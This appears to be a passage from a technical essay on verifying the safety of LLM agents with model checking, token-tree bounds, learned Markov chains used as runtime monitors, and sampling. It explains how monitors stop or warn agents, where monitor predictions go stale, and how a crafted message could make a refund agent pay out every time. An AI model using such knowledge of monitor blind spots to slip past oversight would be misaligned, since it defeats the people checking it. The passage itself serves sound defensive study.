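On Frozen Lake, Mistral seems to have done far better than even the trained baseline, but its chance of reaching the frisbee must also be 0. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which matches an agent that starts in the top row and always answers "up". Such an agent can't leave the grid, so it stays where it is or slips left or right along the row, which has no holes. The two corner squares have two possible successors each and the two middle squares have three, which makes ten transitions. Given where the holes are, no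 other safe behaviour reaches only four states.

An agent that does nothing useful is often safe. A refund agent that never issues refunds can't issue an unsafe one, and a trader that never buys shares keeps its money. So the zero probabilities of bankruptcy may not mean much either. A verifier can check by also computing the probability that the agent completes its task. This takes almost no extra computation, because the verifier has already built the chain and doesn't need to query the language model again.

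The result also depends on the prompt template and the parser. In a third environment, where a taxi must not run out of fuel, DeepSeek-R1 had a risk of 0, but two of its replies didn't contain a valid action. The tool substitutes a default action for such replies, so a different default could change the risk for the same language model.

Fixing the seed has a larger effect. Suppose the refund agent, in some state, issues a refund with probability 0.7. With a fixed seed, it either always issues the refund in that state or never does. The model checker's answer is exact for this fixed-seed agent, but customers will meet a different agent if the deployed service samples its tokens afresh. The program that Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't give them access to the next-token probabilities. Without those, a verifier can estimate the probability of each action by querying each state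 many times, but then the result is no longer exact.

Most of the time goes into running the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 Frozen Lake states, or about 15 minutes per state. Llama needed 13 seconds for all 17. The booking agent with slots had 150,000 memory states, so querying each once would take about 42 hours at one second per query, or less with several computers. The method therefore suits agents that rebuild their prompt from a few fields. It can't handle an agent that keeps its whole conversation, because nearly every prompt would be a new state.

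Testing the model's judgement in only a sample of states may save time. Gross and Spieker (2026) did something similar in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, but their aim was to find out whether language models understand an environment well enough to explain another system's decisions in it. They used a model checker to work out the right answers to questions about seven small environments, such as which action is best in a given state, and then graded three models. The best model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-size one passed 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

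Gross and Spieker point out that a model can pass the tests about the best action and still fail to reach the goal when it has to choose every action itself. Suppose every route to the goal goes through one state. If an agent with a fixed seed picks a useless action there, it will pick that action every time and never reach the goal, however good its other choices are, and only the full chain shows this failure.

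### Checking a tree of possible replies

If the next-token probabilities are available, a verifier doesn't need to fix a seed. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) turns the possible continuations of a text into a Markov chain, which is a tree whose root is the starting text and whose branches each add one token. PCTL is a logic for properties such as "the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below 1%".

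A complete tree would be far too large, so the method prunes it. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. A single "rest" state takes the remaining probability, and the tree doesn't continue from there. A scoring function labels every text in the tree, for example by counting male and female terms, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

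In one test, the starting text was "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and continuations of five tokens. The tree had 94 states for Gemma-7B and about 255,000 for Mistral-7B, because Mistral spreads its probability over more tokens. Building Mistral's tree took more than six hours, and checking it took about seven more. The computed probability of a continuation that leaned towards male terms was 0.0365. Five tokens are only a few words, so even with pruning the method is limited to very short texts.

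To see what they lost by pruning, Gross and colleagues also ran Gemma-2B on the same starting text with different limits and continuations of only two tokens.

| Pruning rule | States | Time in seconds | Probability of male terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9, at most 32,000 tokens | 9,637 | 652 | 0.005 |
| α = 1, at most 9 tokens | 911 | 36 | 0.004 |
| α = 0.9, at most 9 tokens | 499 | 30 | 0.004 |

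Limiting each step to nine tokens removed about 95% of the states and lowered the computed probability by roughly a fifth. The largest tree is also incomplete, since two steps that each drop up to 10% of the probability can lose up to 19% in total.

The paper correctly describes its results as exact for the pruned process. For the language model itself, they are only lower bounds on the probability of reaching such a text. With α = 0.8 and five steps, the tree may cover as little as 0.8^5, or 33%, of the probability. In another test, with α = 0.6 and ten steps, it may cover as little as 0.6%. Coverage can be lower still if the limit on the number of tokens applies first.

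This is a serious problem for safety, because pruning removes improbable tokens and violations are usually improbable. Suppose the refund agent's next output begins a lookup with probability 0.92, a refund with 0.05 and something else with 0.03. With α = 0.9, the tree keeps only the lookup, and the computed probability of a refund is 0. The rest state holds the other 0.08, so the pruned tree shows only that the probability of a refund is between 0 and 0.08. A model checker can use the same tree to compute the probability of ending in a rest state. Adding this to the computed probability of a violation gives an upper bound on the true probability of a violation.

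*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) builds such bounds into the search. At each step, its algorithm runs the language model once to extend the most probable unfinished reply. A separate program checks whether each completed reply violates the property. The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the violating replies found so far, and at most that total plus the probability of all unfinished replies. The algorithm can stop at any time and these bounds will still be correct.

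They also prove that no algorithm can examine all the replies above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. They tested the method on private information, insecure code and toxic language, with five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below a chosen threshold. With the same budget, the algorithm certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based method did.

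Certifying a long reply as safe is much harder, because the search has to account for nearly all of the probability. If every token in a 300-token reply has probability 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 2 × 10^−14, and there may be no small set of replies that covers most of the probability. Tool calls are easier to certify. The refund call with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 would account for 68% of the probability after three runs of the model.

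Both tree methods deal with one reply to one prompt, but a verifier can use them inside a larger model. A search of the token tree can put lower and upper bounds on π(a | c), the probability that the agent picks action a in context c. The environment model must supply the rest of each transition probability, because a refund call looks the same whether or not the customer is an impostor. The verifier would have to repeat the search for every context that matters.

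### Learning a chain from recorded runs

For agents with long contexts, a verifier can group the histories and estimate the transitions from logs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025, revised 2026) uses a chain built this way to monitor agents while they work. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates indicate whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

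The algorithm for learning the chain has four steps:

1. Take the predicates from the safety property.
2. Record a run of the agent and translate it into a sequence of abstract states.
3. Count the moves from each state to each other state. Add one to the count of every move that is physically possible, then divide by the total for the starting state.
4. Continue with more runs until there are enough for the desired accuracy.

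Adding one to each count keeps the estimated probability of a possible move above zero even if the move hasn't been observed. With few runs, this can have a large effect. Suppose a state has three possible successors, one of them unsafe, and the agent has passed through it 30 times without entering the unsafe one. The estimated probability of the unsafe move is then 1/33, or 3%. An agent that visited that state 20 times would have a predicted 46% chance of making the unsafe move at least once, even though that move was never observed.

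During a run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state. If the probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The monitor computes these probabilities in advance, so each check is fast, taking less than 50 milliseconds in a timing test with at most 32 abstract states.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

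| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor reduced unsafe runs by 93.6%, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Without a monitor, the shares of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so it seems that every run was either unsafe or successful. With the strictest monitor, they add up to only 13%. Cancelling 87% of runs at random would have lowered the unsafe share to about 5.3% and the completed share to about 7.7%. The monitor achieved a lower unsafe share and a higher completed share than that, so its predictions are useful, but much of the improvement in safety comes from the agent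 doing less.

Warning the agent seems like a better compromise. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction, and the agent then decides how to continue. With warnings, unsafe runs fell by about 65%, and the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues report a completion rate of 80.4%, but that is the share of the original completions that remained.

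A warning also changes the agent's context, so it may change the agent's behaviour. The learned chain comes from runs without warnings, and Wang, Wei and colleagues don't update it during monitoring. After the first warning, the monitor's predictions therefore still describe an agent that hasn't received one. The 14.07% in the table is a direct measurement, so it doesn't have this problem. But to predict the monitored agent's risk from a chain, a verifier would need to record new runs with the monitor switched on.

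The threshold also affects how often the monitor raises false alarms. The paper gives false-alarm rates only for its other test, on the Apollo self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model. On safe drives, there were no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but the rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest advance warning of a violation, 38.66 seconds, also came at 0.7. At 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

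### What the guarantee for a learned chain covers

Wang, Wei and colleagues also calculate how many runs they would need to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the safety probability from the learned chain is within ten percentage points of the true one. For the household agent, this takes between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task. They used 30, and they say that their experiments test whether the monitor is useful and don't certify the learned chains.

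The required number varies so much because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up to large errors in the answer. In the three-state refund chain, an open ticket went wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and the risk per ticket was 0.1. If the true probability were 0.02, with 0.08 for closing properly, the risk would be 0.2. A ticket takes ten steps on average, so an error of 0.01 in the probability of going wrong at each step becomes an error of 0.1 in the risk.

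In this case the error grows by a factor of ten, and the required number of observations grows with the square of that factor. For the household chains, the factor used in the guarantee was between 1 and 481. For the driving chains it was between 10^7 and 10^8, because the car almost always stays in the same abstract state from one moment to the next, so a guarantee for those chains would take an impractical number of runs. A weaker guarantee, covering only the property the monitor checks, takes between 185 and 1,016 runs.

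Even 100,000 runs would not fix a bad choice of states. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction. It assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain and bounds the error from sampling only some of its runs. In the earlier example of order records with a misleading note, more runs would only have made the merged chain's wrong answer more precise.

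The guarantee also depends on which tasks the verifier runs. By default, the algorithm picks each possible input with equal probability. If half of the test tickets came from impostors, a chain learned from them would greatly overestimate how often the refund agent pays impostors in a shop where they send only 5% of tickets.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds error ranges to a learned chain. It computes them in two ways, from the transition counts and by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs. In its simulations, the two kinds of range typically agreed to within about 0.01. These ranges too measure only the uncertainty from limited data. If a grouping is wrong, both methods can give narrow ranges around a wrong answer, so the grouping has to be tested first.

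A developer can still use a learned chain to answer questions that can't be answered from a success rate alone. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of a company that has measured a refund agent's success rate at 72% and wants to know what would happen with a larger step limit or a fallback search tool. With a chain, the company can change the limit or a few transitions and compute the answer without rerunning the whole test. This works only if the chain is accurate and the change doesn't affect the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

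Other researchers use learned state machines purely for prediction. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact state machines in milliseconds by recording which step directly follows which. These machines helped predict an agent's next step, detect failures and stop failing runs early. These uses don't require a guarantee that the predicted probabilities are correct.

### Counting failures without a model

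If the verifier needs only the agent's overall risk, the simplest method is to run the agent many times and count the violations. This avoids bad groupings. For the tickets with and without the misleading note, it would give a ten-step risk close to the true average of 18.5%, even if the verifier did not know about the note.

The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses it to estimate the probability that runs of a Markov chain satisfy a property. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, a verifier needs

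n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40) / 0.02, or 185 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so 185 runs are enough whether the agent has three states or 10^5,301,030. This is also the lowest number for ProbGuard's weaker guarantee. For a single overall probability, learning a chain therefore needs at least as many runs as counting failures.

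However, an error of 0.1 is too large for most safety questions. With one refund allowed per ticket, the refund agent's chance of an unsafe refund was at most 0.0975, so an estimate with that error might not distinguish it from zero. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

If the verifier expects no failures, another approach takes less work. An agent that fails with probability p completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Once this probability is below 0.05, n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This requires about 3/p runs.

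| Level | Runs to estimate the risk to within this level | Clean runs to show the risk is below this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185 | 29 |
| 1% | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 1.8 million | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 1.8 trillion | About 3 million |

Three million one-minute runs would take 5.7 years if run one after another. A large company could run them in parallel in a simulated shop, but it would have to start again after every change to the model or the prompt. A failure rate of 1% may be a more relevant target for a refund agent, and the 299 clean runs it requires are easy to get, but that target might not be strict enough for an agent that prescribes medication or controls machinery.

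Sampling also needs runs that end, and a finite run can't show what would have happened later. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) notes that sampling can't determine whether a property with no time limit holds unless something is known about the system. A lower bound on the transition probabilities helps. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) gives an algorithm that uses this bound for finite Markov chains, without requiring knowledge of the chain's structure.

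Suppose an agent has worked safely for 1,000 steps. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the agent would probably have left its usual routine by now if it could. But if some transitions have a probability of 10^−12, the 1,000 steps are very little evidence of what happens eventually. Under full sampling, many tokens have tiny probabilities, so a lower limit on transition probabilities would be of little use for a language model. It is much easier to cap the agent's steps and verify the property up to that cap.

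The main weakness of sampling is that it covers only situations like those in the sample. A message that makes the agent pay out every time might turn up in one of a million ordinary tickets, but an attacker who found it could send it in every ticket. Clean test runs with ordinary customers don't rule out such a message, so a verifier worried about attacks needs a worst-case bound.

The small program that controlled the refund agent's payments gave such a bound, 0.0095, without any runs of the language model. The bound still relied on estimates of how many customers are impostors and how often impostors answer the security question correctly. But a developer can check these estimates separately, and they don't change when somebody replaces the language model.

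### Questions to ask of a guarantee

None of these methods gives exact answers for a realistic agent of any size. Dantas and colleagues likewise found that no method is sound, complete and scalable at once. The verified systems in their survey handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a software-engineering task can take hundreds. Of those systems, only ProbGuard was built on a probabilistic model of the agent.

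One person did most of the selection for the survey, and a later check found 11 relevant papers it had missed. Its 38 studies don't include *BEAVER* or the two 2025 papers on model checking by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb. These papers don't contradict the survey's overall finding, because querying every state gives exact results only for agents without memory and with a fixed seed, and the tree methods cover only single replies. Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain, usually because it came from one or two studies in narrow settings.

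Anyone who has to rely on a guarantee for an agent can learn a lot from a few questions:

- Which agent does it cover? A result applies to one combination of language model, prompt, parser, sampling settings and memory. If a monitor can write to the prompt, it is part of the agent too.
- Does the formal property match the real requirement? In a test that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of its translations were valid, but only about 25% had the right meaning.
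- Which customers, tasks and starting states does it assume? An average over ordinary tickets is no protection against someone who is looking for a weak point.
- What did the verifier leave out, and does the result allow for it? Pruned tokens and runs that hit a step limit should count as possible violations.
- If the model merges histories, how well does it predict new runs of different lengths? A large sample doesn't make up for a bad grouping.
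- How large is the error compared with the risk? An error of ten percentage points is no help in deciding whether a risk is below 1%.
- Does the calculation treat errors as independent? *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) warns that this can severely underestimate the risk when an agent uses several tools in a row. If two fraud detectors each miss 5% of impostors, both miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same people.
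- How often does the agent complete its task under the same conditions? Mistral never fell into the water, but it never reached the frisbee either.
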